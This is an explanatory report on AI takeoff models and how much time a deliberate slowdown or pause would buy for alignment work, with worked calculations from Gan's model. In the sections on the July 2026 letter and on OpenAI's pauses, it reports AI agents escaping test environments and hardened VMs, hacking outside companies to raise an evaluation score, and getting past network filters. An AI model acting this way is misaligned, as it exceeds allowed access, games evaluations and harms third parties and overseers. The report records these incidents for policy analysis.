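# How much time a deliberate AI slowdown would buy for alignment, according to takeoff models

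## Takeoff models and their full-speed assumption

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. Forecasters use these models to estimate, for instance, how many months might pass between an AI that can write all of a company's software and one that outperforms human experts at almost every kind of thinking. The models have three main inputs. Compute is the stock of specialised chips that developers use to train AI systems, run experiments and serve customers. Research labour comes from people at first and increasingly from AI. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer's algorithms and data get from each unit of compute.

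These inputs form a feedback loop. Labour and compute produce better software, which makes AI more capable. More capable AI then supplies more research labour, so the next improvement comes sooner. How far the loop runs depends largely on how quickly new discoveries become harder to make.

A deliberate slowdown would weaken or interrupt this loop, in the hope that researchers use the extra time for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Most published takeoff models give no direct estimate of how much time a slowdown would add, because their builders wanted to know how fast AI would improve if nobody held back. Full speed here means that a developer divides its compute as usual and does not deliberately restrain its progress. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts the usual division at half for capability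 research, 5 percent for safety research and the remainder for customers. A developer at full speed could therefore still go faster by moving compute from customers to capability research.

### Effective compute, returns to research and the milestones

Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. One calculation with 2025 software, in his example, may be worth ten with 2020 software. On this measure a developer that doubles its chips makes the same progress as one that halves the compute its algorithms need. Davidson splits physical compute further, into the amount of computation a dollar buys and the number of dollars spent, so that for the largest training run:

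growth in effective compute = growth in software efficiency + growth in computation per dollar + growth in spending

Freezing spending to slow AI down would set one term of the sum to zero but leave the other two in place. The measure is also limited because Davidson does not include data as a separate input, and he treats every new algorithm as a multiplier on compute, which rules out an entirely new kind of AI.

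Returns to research describe how much further progress a given increase in research input yields as researchers use up the easier discoveries. The clearest formal statement comes from the research organisation Forethought, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Write S for the level of software, L for research labour and C for the compute available for experiments. Then

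dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β), with R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

The exponent λ captures the waste from many researchers working in parallel, β captures how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and α is the weight of labour relative to experiment compute. The other letters are constants. Once AI has fully automated the research, labour grows in proportion to software, so L = dS, where d is a constant. If C is held fixed, the equations then imply that each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before.

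Forethought combines the exponents into a ratio, r = λα/β. Successive doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. Small differences in the exponents compound over successive doublings. If λα is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last, so the eleventh takes half as long as the first. If β is 0.6 instead, r is about 0.83 and the eleventh takes twice as long as the first. Forethought's range for r includes values on both sides of 1, so doublings could get either shorter or longer. The model also caps how good software can get, and r falls to zero as software approaches that cap.

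These equations let labour substitute for experiment compute fairly easily, an assumption Forethought itself flags as important. It matters a great deal for restraint, because the less easily AI researchers can make up for missing compute, the more a limit on compute slows progress.

In most of the recent debate, takeoff is the period between two milestones defined in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The first, the Automated Coder, is an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff. A company at this milestone would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The second, top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group has used 1.5 years as a working figure for the length of takeoff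 at full speed. It acknowledges that its translation from skill at AI research into general capability, on which the second milestone depends, is very rough.

### How each model allocates its inputs

Every takeoff model needs a rule for how much compute and labour goes into research. The rules vary more than one might expect.

Davidson's framework is the oldest of the models here, and AI progress has outpaced its assumptions. It simulates the transition from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence). His best guess is that training the second requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. The allocation rule is a spending trend. Davidson (2023) explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that spending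 accelerates as AGI gets closer, because the profits and strategic advantages become obvious. When takeoff lasts less than a year in his simulations, a central reason is that developers following this rule quickly put a larger fraction of the world's chips into the biggest training run.

A user can enter a slower spending path by hand, but the framework does not model developers spending less because they see danger. Davidson discusses deliberate slowing in his text, but the simulation does not include it. He lists it among the reasons progress might be slower than expected after the 20 percent mark, and he expects superintelligence within a year of AGI "absent humanity choosing to go slower", which he says humanity definitely should do.

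In *GATE* (2025), the research group Epoch AI replaced the trend with an optimising investor. GATE is an integrated assessment model, which joins a technology to the whole economy, as climate economists do with emissions. Investment buys compute, which is used to train and run AI systems. Those systems automate work, and part of the extra output is reinvested. The model solves for how much to invest and how to divide compute between training new systems and running existing ones. The costs it includes are economic. Epoch AI offers add-ons for investor uncertainty, for workers who cannot easily change jobs and for the benefits of research that spill over to others, but none represents a loss of control over AI. An uncertain investor may well spend less, but for fear of a poor return.

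Forethought's model includes almost no decisions about allocation. Compute stays constant after full automation, all of it serves capability research, and the AI labour that better software creates goes straight back into improving software. Forethought states that the scenario has no pauses to help people understand developments, ensure safety or assess legal risk. It held compute constant as a simplification, to isolate what software alone can do, rather than to represent a cap. The simulation still shows what would continue if an authority froze the amount of research compute and did nothing else. An earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that dramatically more advanced systems could follow within months even with compute held constant.

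The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most detailed of the four. It takes as inputs the leading developer's projected compute and human workforce at each date, and divides the compute in fixed percentages among training, experiments and running AI coders. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the developer completes. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how valuable each experiment is. As the coders improve, experiment compute becomes the bottleneck and further gains in coding matter less. A fast takeoff then usually requires research taste to improve faster than ideas become harder to find.

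The builders considered letting the developer choose the optimal split between experiments and training. They left this out, partly because they were unsure what the developer should optimise. A company that wanted the most capable model by the end of the year would put everything into experiments and then, on some date, switch everything to training. Modelling this choice might have been more realistic, but it would not have made the developer more restrained.

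The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts during 2026 but did not settle on a single date. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A delayed second-quarter update improved the modelling and shortened the forecasts slightly.

The research organisation METR, which measures what AI systems can do, also built a simpler, related model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), compute continues to grow at current rates. METR calls its assumptions deliberately conservative, and Forethought says the same of its assumption of constant compute. Both mean that they are pessimistic about the technology. Developers in these models still move as fast as their inputs allow.

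### Where restraint could enter

None of this makes the models useless for studying a slowdown. Most of them contain inputs that somebody could turn down on purpose.

| Existing input | Where it appears | What restraint would change |
|---|---|---|
| Division of compute | Fixed percentages in the AI Futures Project's model | Less for experiments and training, more for customers or safety research |
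| Total compute or spending | The spending trend in Davidson; the compute series in the AI Futures Project's model | Slower purchases of chips |
| AI research labour | Labour proportional to software in Forethought | Fewer AI researchers, older ones, or a transfer of some to alignment |
| The investor's objective | The optimisation in Epoch AI's GATE | Loss of control counted as a cost |

However, manually reducing an input by a fixed percentage cannot represent every kind of slowdown. A real developer might race until its models reached some capability, pause for a few months and then resume. The months gained are also worth more for alignment if the compute taken from capability research goes to alignment work rather than to serving customers. A model can capture that difference only if it includes the effects of safety research.

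The AI Futures Project took a first step in August 2026, when it ran the latest version of its own model under deliberate limits, among them a much smaller allocation for capability research and a rule that only older models may assist with AI research. Gan went further and made the division of compute the centre of a new model. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and rises at the rate

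dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months in Gan's scenario. The research share, x, is the fraction of that compute used to make models more capable. The research elasticity, ε, measures how strongly research speed responds to research compute. Gan sets it at one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, and halving the research share lowers it by about 29 percent. The function φ(F) represents the feedback loop, which makes research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start for the same compute.

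In Gan's model, x is the share of compute a developer spends on capability research, and setting it to zero stops that research. The shares for capability research, safety research and customers must add up to one, so compute taken from one use goes to the others. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger from every later AI model. Gan uses this structure to compare six rules for slowing a developer down.

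Gan's model represents choices more realistically than Forethought's, but it represents research in less detail. Forethought separates the growth of AI labour from the growing difficulty of discoveries, whereas Gan combines both in φ(F), so the model has no separate parameter for returns to research. Gan also takes the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so any agreement between Gan's model and the AI Futures Project's about how long takeoff lasts is not independent evidence.

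### The employees' letter of July 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the people asking how much time a slowdown would add for alignment work were mostly modellers. On July 21, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI so that society could strengthen its defences against the new capabilities.

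A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until no one can understand or control the results, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberate pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatories a day after publication, a little under half of them from Anthropic. According to tallies he quotes, the signatories made up about 4 percent of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

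In their letter, the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Experts told Nolan that a company acting alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, which is why the request went to a government. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the wording understated the danger. For a modeller, the more obvious gap is that the letter doesn't specify how many months a slowdown should last or at what capability level it should happen.

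More detailed proposals followed within days. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Takeoff models use similar terms, since their basic output is a date for each level of capability. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers a conditional version. If automated research crosses a threshold of serious risk, IFP says, policymakers should encourage companies to move compute and talent away from the riskiest work and into safety, resilience or wider use of existing AI. IFP adds that AI research "paced" in this way might still improve capabilities much faster than today. So a developer could be slowing down relative to its full-speed path while the public saw AI advancing faster than ever.

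## What counts as a month bought

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, who had signed the employees' letter, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI developers must improve capabilities more slowly and "make wise use of the time we gain". According to Gan, Amodei thinks a slowdown could yield a year or two for alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

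There are at least three ways to count the months a slowdown buys. The first is how many months it delays top-expert-dominating AI. The second is the furthest the leader falls behind its full-speed schedule along the way, which may be more than the final delay. The third is how much longer or shorter a time researchers have to work with very capable AI before the takeoff period ends. These numbers can differ a lot, and one can fall while the others rise. Gan's model is small enough to calculate all three by hand.

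### The equation and where restraint acts

Gan's equation for the speed of progress, once more, is:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

F is capability, K is total compute, x is the share of compute used for research, and ε is the research elasticity, which determines how much research capacity the research compute xK provides. Gan sets φ(F), the productivity of research done with a model of capability F, to θ · 10^F, where the constant θ sets the overall speed.

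Since φ grows as 10^F, research at F = 0.5 is about 3.2 times as fast as at the Automated Coder for the same compute. F is not a benchmark score, and a value such as 0.5 does not correspond to any named ability.

A pause on capability research sets the research share x to zero, and a cap on research compute lowers it. Because of the exponent ε, a cap reduces speed less than proportionally. With ε at one half, a developer would have to cut its research share by three quarters, from 50 percent to 12.5 percent, to halve its speed at a given capability.

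A limit on chips acts on K. Halving K on a given day slows research exactly as much as halving x, but the effect of limiting K's growth builds up over time. If total compute stopped growing at the Automated Coder, the takeoff period in Gan's baseline would last about 32 months instead of 18. None of Gan's six rules works this way, because compute grows on the same schedule under all of them.

A ban on using new models for research acts on φ. The developer's best model may have capability F, but the developer's research runs at the productivity of an older model. The ban slows research only a little at first, when models improve slowly, but a great deal later. On the full-speed path, a developer limited to nine-month-old models would lose about a third of its research speed at month 9 and 85 percent at month 18. Under an actual ban, the later loss would be smaller because slower progress would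 narrow the gap between old and new models.

### The baseline and its full-speed dates

Gan combines a few judgments from the AI Futures Project with several assumptions of his own.

| Input | Baseline value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Longest delay the leader can afford | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate of China's catch-up time |
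| Growth of total compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Research elasticity, ε | 0.5 | Gan's assumption |
| Research share, x | 50 percent | Gan's assumption |
| Research speed at the end, for the same compute | 10 times the initial speed | Gan's assumption |

Gan then chooses θ so that the takeoff period lasts 18 months. He also uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI if development proceeds at full speed, which doesn't affect the dates.

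The borrowed figures are tentative. The AI Futures Project offered 18 months "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff. Its published forecasts for this stretch, as Gan summarises them, have medians between 9 and 18 months and 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years. The 18-month baseline is at the slow end of the medians, but much slower takeoffs remain possible.

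Some of Gan's own assumptions can be compared with data. For the growth of compute, Gan cites a 2022 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who found that the compute used to train machine-learning models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. That figure covers only training, not a developer's total compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) also compares the baseline with Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, which matches the baseline, though Gan regards it as a fast case. Serving paying customers took at most 27 to 38 percent of that spending, against 45 percent in the baseline. A real developer may therefore devote more than half of its compute to research, although the share not used for customers also includes other internal uses. Gan cites no measurements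 for the elasticity or the tenfold speed-up.

The full-speed dates follow from the equation in a few steps. If compute doubles every six months and ε is one half, research capacity doubles every twelve. Moving φ(F) to the left-hand side and adding up progress from the Automated Coder onwards gives 1 − 10^(−F) on one side and 2^(t/12) − 1 on the other, each multiplied by a constant, with t in months. The constants cancel when both sides are divided by their values at the end of the takeoff period, where F is 1 and t is 18:

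(1 − 10^(−F)) / 0.9 = (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1)

At the halfway point, F = 0.5, the left side is 0.76. The denominator on the right is 1.83, so 2^(t/12) is 2.39 and t is 15.1 months. The upper half of the capability range takes only the remaining 2.9 months.

The same formula gives 11 months for the first quarter of the range, 4.1 for the second, 1.9 for the third and 1 for the last. The developer's speed rises 28-fold over the takeoff period because research capacity grows 2.8-fold and better models multiply that by ten. The developer covers about 1.2 percent of the range per month at the start and 35 percent per month by the end.

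This result depends most on the assumed tenfold speed-up. Without it, and with θ adjusted to keep the total at 18 months, the upper half would take 6.8 months. The length of the takeoff period matters less. In Gan's version with a 36-month takeoff period, the upper half takes 4.1 months, so doubling the total adds little more than a month to the part where AI is most capable.

The research share, however, no longer appears in the formula. It affects the results only because a developer's full-speed share determines how large a cut a given cap makes. A cap at 25 percent halves the share for a developer that normally spends 50 percent on research, and cuts it by more for one that normally spends 70 percent.

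### Three ways to count the months

Gan dates capabilities under a slowdown with what he calls a research clock, which measures accumulated research capacity instead of months. A slowed developer reaches a given capability once it has accumulated as much capacity as the full-speed developer had when it reached that capability. At full speed, the clock reads 2^(t/12) − 1 after t months, which is 1 at month 12 and 1.83 at the end (month 18).

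Suppose a developer halves its research share for the first 12 months after the Automated Coder and then returns to its usual share. During the slowdown, its clock runs at 0.71 of the normal rate, so at month 12 it reads 0.71 instead of 1. At full speed the developer would have reached 0.71 at month 9.3, so it is 2.7 months behind schedule.

From then on the shortfall on the clock stays at 0.29, but the developer needs less and less time to make it up because its compute keeps growing. It reaches the halfway point 2.0 months late and top-expert-dominating AI 1.7 months late. So it crosses the upper half of the range about 0.3 months faster than it would have without the slowdown, because it arrives with more compute. This is a mild case of compute overhang, in which compute that accumulates during a slowdown speeds up progress afterwards.

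The developer bought 1.7 months if the measure is the delay of the final milestone. This is the most natural reading of "postponing" advanced AI, and the relevant one for anyone who wants more calendar time before takeoff ends, for instance to pass a law.

If the question is how exposed the developer was to a rival, the answer is 2.7. Gan defines the lead used as the largest delay at any capability level:

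D = max over F of [t(F) − t₀(F)]

Here t(F) is the date at which the slowed developer reaches capability F, and t₀(F) is the full-speed date. The maximum matters because a rival could overtake at any level, not just the last one. A developer with two months to spare would have exceeded its limit by month 12, even though its final delay is only 1.7 months. The difference between the maximum delay and the final delay is much larger for a complete stop. A developer that pauses for 12 months at the Automated Coder uses 12 months of lead but finishes only 5.2 months late.

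Lead used measures the leader's delay against its own schedule. This version of the model has no rival, so it does not show whether anyone would overtake the leader. A number of months is also a poor guide to how far apart two developers' AI systems are. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates the capability gap, measured in F, from the calendar lag. In its scenario, a rival six months behind when the leader reaches the Automated Coder is less than 0.06 lower on the capability scale, whereas the last six months of takeoff at full speed cover about 0.7 of the scale.

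The remaining quantity is the time a slowdown adds at high capability. If "high" means the upper half of the range, this is the delay at F = 1 minus the delay at F = 0.5. The year-long halving delays F = 1 by 1.7 months and F = 0.5 by 2.0 months, so it shortens the time available with the most capable AI by 0.3 months.

Time gained late in takeoff may matter most for alignment. The AI Futures Project argues that this time is worth more because moving too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AI systems can do more of the alignment work. It objects to capping research at a constant percentage of compute because most of the extra time would come while AI capability is still relatively low, which it calls "the opposite of what we want".

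Gan's equation supports this. The table shows what happens when a developer halves its research share at different times. All figures are in months.

| When the developer halves its research share | Delay of the final milestone | Lead used | Added time in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months only | 1.7 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Whole takeoff period | 4.1 | 4.1 | +0.4 |
| From the halfway point onwards | 1.1 | 1.1 | +1.1 |

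Halving the share throughout delays the end by 4.1 months, as Gan also calculates. Without compute growth, the delay would be 7.5 months. The developer also uses 4.1 months of its lead, because it falls further behind at every step under a constant cap. But 3.1 months of the delay come in the first quarter of the capability range, and less than half a month in the upper half. Waiting until the halfway point to halve the share uses about a quarter as much lead and adds roughly three times as much time at high capability.

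A developer willing to accept the full 4.1-month delay could do better still by running at full speed to the halfway point and then cutting its research share to about 7 percent. The upper half would then take 7 months instead of 2.9, so the whole delay would fall where AI is most capable.

That comparison makes late action look better than it is, because it assumes that the developer knows when it has reached the halfway point and can respond at once. At full speed, only 2.9 months remain by then, so a two-month argument over whether the moment had come would use up most of that time. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about waiting even for the Automated Coder, because by the time people agree that AI has reached it, more dangerous milestones may already have passed, or the government may have changed its mind. Early months also have some value of their own, because safety research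 done then can protect later models.

The halfway point is only a stand-in, because the model doesn't include the capability at which AI stops being controllable or the one at which it becomes a useful alignment researcher, and these may differ. Gan places three quarters of the full-speed danger in the upper half, but this is an assumption. If "high capability" began at F = 0.75 instead, the added time for the three cases in the table would be −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3 months. These amounts are smaller because the last quarter takes only a month at full speed, but the order is the same and the early halving still shortens the time at the top.

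## Pausing at one capability level

In Gan's model, a pause cuts the research share x to zero for a fixed number of months, so capability stays where it was when the pause began, whereas halving x only slows the developer down. Total compute keeps doubling every six months, as it might if data centres already under construction opened on schedule.

The model has two kinds of pause, which differ in how they use the compute freed by the pause. In an all-inference pause, the developer spends all its compute on inference, running finished models for customers. The AI Futures Project suggests this as the simplest way to pace AI. Companies would have to leave idle any compute they couldn't sell. In what Gan calls a pause with safety, customers keep their usual 45 percent of compute and the share for safety research rises from 5 to 55 percent.

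Both kinds of pause delay AI by the same number of months, because only x appears in the equation for capability, but they differ in how much researchers can do in that time. Even an all-inference pause allows some safety work, since Gan assumes that half of what a developer normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute and can come, for example, from studying models already in use.

The all-inference version is easier to enforce because an auditor only has to check that no one is using compute to train or improve models, without having to judge whether an experiment counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project still regards it as a stopgap until the government can let training resume under other limits.

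### The finish date after a pause

Gan's formula for the date of each later milestone follows from the research clock, which reads 2^(t/12) − 1 after t months at full speed. Suppose the developer pauses at month z for d months. The clock stops, so by the end of the pause it is behind by the amount it would otherwise have gained:

C = 2^((z+d)/12) − 2^(z/12)

When research resumes with the usual share, the developer has as much research compute as it would have had on that date without the pause. Its clock therefore runs at the normal rate again and stays exactly C behind, so at month t it reads 2^(t/12) − 1 − C. To reach the capability that a full-speed developer reaches at month t₀, the clock must read 2^(t₀/12) − 1. Setting the two readings equal gives

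2^(t/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + C

and so

t = 12 · log₂(2^(t₀/12) + C)

At full speed, the developer reaches top-expert-dominating AI at month 18, and 2^(18/12) is 2.83. For a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder, C is 2 − 1 = 1. The right-hand side of the first equation is then 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, which gives t = 23.2 months. The 12-month pause therefore delays top-expert-dominating AI by 5.2 months.

| 12-month pause begins | Capability during the pause | Finish | Delay of the finish | Time from resumption to finish |
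|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0 | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 11.2 months instead of 18 |
| Month 10 | 0.21 | Month 26.5 | 8.5 months | 4.5 months instead of 8 |
| Month 15 | 0.49 | Month 28.6 | 10.6 months | 1.6 months instead of 3 |

Gan reports the 5.2-month delay. The other figures in the table and the variations below were calculated for this report using his formulas and baseline values.

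All three pauses use 12 months of lead, because the first milestone above the paused level arrives a year late. A later pause preserves more of that delay, because the developer has more compute when it stops and so gives up more research. The developer loses 1 unit on the research clock if the year starts at the Automated Coder and 2.38 units if it starts at month 15, compared with the 1.83 units needed for the whole takeoff period. The longer delay doesn't make a late pause safer, because the developer spends the year with a more capable and possibly more dangerous model.

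Longer pauses delay the finish by a larger share of their length. A one-month pause at the Automated Coder level delays it by about 11 days, and a six-month pause delays it by 2.4 months. A two-year pause delays it by 12.5 months, well over twice as much as a one-year pause.

The formula does not include φ(F), so the finish dates would be the same if research became three times as productive over the takeoff period instead of ten times, as long as takeoff at full speed still lasted 18 months. The finish dates are therefore more robust than the estimates of time at high capability.

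### Compute overhang

Compute overhang causes the missing months in the table. During a 12-month pause, the developer's compute quadruples. With a research elasticity of one half, research then restarts at twice its pre-pause speed, even though the AI model is the same.

This advantage shrinks at later milestones, because by then a developer that never paused would also have more compute. After a pause at the Automated Coder, the developer passes the final milestone 35 percent faster than it would have without pausing. After a pause at month 15, the advantage has little time to shrink, and the developer passes the final milestone 84 percent faster.

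How strong the overhang is depends on the growth of compute and the research elasticity, which enter the formula only as a product. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, a year's pause at the Automated Coder would delay the finish by 7.6 months. Halving the elasticity to 0.25 has the same effect. If research speed rose in full proportion to compute, with an elasticity of 1, the delay would be only 2.8 months. (These figures keep takeoff at 18 months; a longer takeoff would give the developer more time to catch up.)

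Gan treats compute growth as given, but a pause might well change it. Investors may be less willing to fund new data centres if the developer cannot train better models. But an all-inference pause more than doubles the compute available to paying customers, and the developer could spend the extra revenue on chips. We cannot tell from the model which effect is larger.

A pause also gives researchers an extra year with one model but less time with every stronger model than they would have had at full speed. The upper half of the capability range takes 2.9 months at full speed, 2.1 months after a pause at the Automated Coder, and 1.5 months after a pause at month 15.

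The last figure is a little misleading because the developer is just short of the halfway point at month 15. If it paused a few days later, the whole pause would fall in the upper half and would gain 10.6 months instead of losing 1.4. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the paused model is good enough to help with alignment, or already has the faults that researchers need to study. If those faults appear only in stronger models, pausing and then returning to the usual research share leaves researchers less time to deal with them than not pausing at all.

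### Three ways out of a pause

The developer loses most of the year's delay only if it returns to its usual research share. Gan also describes what he calls a replay, in which it resumes on the original schedule, one year late. Since its compute has quadrupled in the meantime, it needs only a quarter of its usual share to do the same amount of research. For a pause of d months, the share is

x = 50 percent × 2^(−d/6)

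which is 12.5 percent after a year. The developer then has exactly as much research compute at each stage as it would have had at the same stage on the full-speed path. Every later milestone arrives 12 months late, and the finish comes at month 30.

A third option is to halt the growth of compute during the pause and then resume it from the same level. The developer can then return to its usual 50 percent and still finish at month 30. Gan calibrates his model with a pause of this kind, which represents the AI Futures Project's proposal that outside assessors limit each company's risk.

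| After a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder | Research share after the pause | Finish | Time in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual research share | 50 percent | Month 23.2 | 2.1 months |
| Replay | 12.5 percent | Month 30 | 2.9 months |
| Compute growth halted during the pause | 50 percent | Month 30 | 2.9 months |

None of these routes gives researchers more time in the upper half than they would have had at full speed. The replay and the halt in compute growth only keep researchers from having less.

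Shares between 12.5 and 50 percent give intermediate results. For example, a developer that resumes with 25 percent of its compute finishes 8.4 months late. The AI Futures Project's next step after a stopgap pause would be stricter than Gan's replay, because the project's example limits would leave only about 5 percent of compute for capability research.

The replay is attractive because seven eighths of a much larger stock of compute can go to customers and safety research. Its weakness is that someone must hold the developer to one eighth of its compute for another 18 months after the pause, while the developer could double its research speed at any time by returning to its usual share. If the limit failed nine months after research resumed, the developer would finish the remaining research in about five months instead of nine, and the total delay would be 8.1 months instead of 12.

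Halting compute growth removes that temptation because the developer has no spare compute when it resumes, but this works only if chips don't pile up elsewhere. If manufacturers kept producing chips and delivered the backlog at the end of the pause, the developer would be in the same position as one that had never stopped buying. The AI Futures Project raises a similar concern about compute left idle under an international agreement.

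### What continues during a pause

In Gan's equation, progress is zero when x is zero, but a real developer would still employ people who think about algorithms, and they could line up ideas to test as soon as the pause ended. The AI Futures Project names two other ways developers could make progress during an all-inference pause. Companies might generate training data and store it for later, and human engineers would keep making inference more efficient. More efficient inference lets a developer serve more customers with the same chips and, after the pause, run more AI researchers.

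Developers could also get around the rule through their customers. A developer might pay an outside company to generate training data with the developer's models and send it back, or it might later train on records of its customers' use. To close these routes, the AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on any data they retain from serving customers. It says that even if these routes stayed open, companies could not train frontier models during the pause.

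Nobody has measured this hidden progress, but Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much it could shorten the delay. Suppose stored data and new ideas made all research after a year's pause 20 percent more productive. If the developer paused at the Automated Coder and then returned to its usual share, the finish would be 3.8 months late instead of 5.2. Under a replay, it would be 10 months late instead of 12. Research would have to become about 2.2 times as productive to cancel the delay entirely in the first case, which seems a lot for a year without experiments.

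Capability can also keep advancing during a pause with safety, because safety research may improve it. In one of Gan's variants, each unit of safety compute contributes a fifth as much to capability as a unit of ordinary research compute. A developer with 55 percent of its compute in safety research would still advance at about 46 percent of its usual speed during the pause. A year-long pause of this kind at the Automated Coder would delay the finish by only 3 months. The all-inference pause avoids the problem by giving safety research no compute.

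### The argument that a pause speeds up takeoff

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an online post from an earlier debate about pausing AI, argues that potential software improvements can accumulate, as compute can. It models capability as the sum of the logarithms of training spending, computation per dollar and software efficiency. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed threshold. Each term has its own overhang, which is the possible improvement that developers have not yet made.

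Because the threshold is fixed, less progress in one term before takeoff means more in the others. If developers stop improving software but keep buying chips, they reach the threshold with more compute and worse software. Takeoff then begins with many software improvements still to make, and these are the quickest kind because they don't require building a supercomputer first. A larger training run also requires a larger cluster, which the developer can use after training to run more copies of the new AI as researchers.

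The post simulated faster spending as a stand-in for a software pause, which it argues would have similar effects. When developers used up the room for higher spending three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Without the extra AI researchers, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. Almost the whole result therefore depends on the effect of those researchers, which the post warns may be greatly overestimated. Several of the parameters are arbitrary, and the result disappears if spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway.

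Gan's model supports a weaker version of the argument. Progress after a pause is faster at every capability level than at full speed, but after a 12-month pause it is never more than twice as fast, and the finish still comes later. The post considers only maximum speed and leaves out the time gained beforehand. It also concerns a pause before takeoff that mostly affects software, whereas the developer in Gan's model stops all capability research during takeoff.

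One commenter on the post pointed out that the room for higher spending grows as the world makes more AI chips, so raising spending early would give it less time to grow. This weakens the post's case against early spending, but it doesn't support pausing, which would give that room more time to grow.

The other reply is that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody is controlling it, and a pause combined with strong coordination might be how people gain that control. In Gan's replay, for example, the developer has enough compute to go faster but doesn't use it to do so. But Gan assumes that the developer obeys, and a developer with a rival close behind would have good reason not to.

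### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were much shorter than the ones in Gan's model and were meant to repair security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The pause covered only the latest models that the company intended to release. It followed the hack of Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills.

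OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold afterwards, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Many jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work had priority. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards. It was acting alone, and Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

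The September pause was broader. On September 20, an AI agent in training that was not supposed to have live internet access found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Taken literally, the restriction on tools would also have stopped staff from using those models as coding agents, so the pause may have reduced AI research labour as well as research compute.

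Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision on the wider pause came within hours of another disclosure by OpenAI, on September 25, that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents acted unexpectedly on US government websites. On October 23, the company announced that it had resumed training after barring its most advanced models from the internet during training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had also set its strongest models to attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet.

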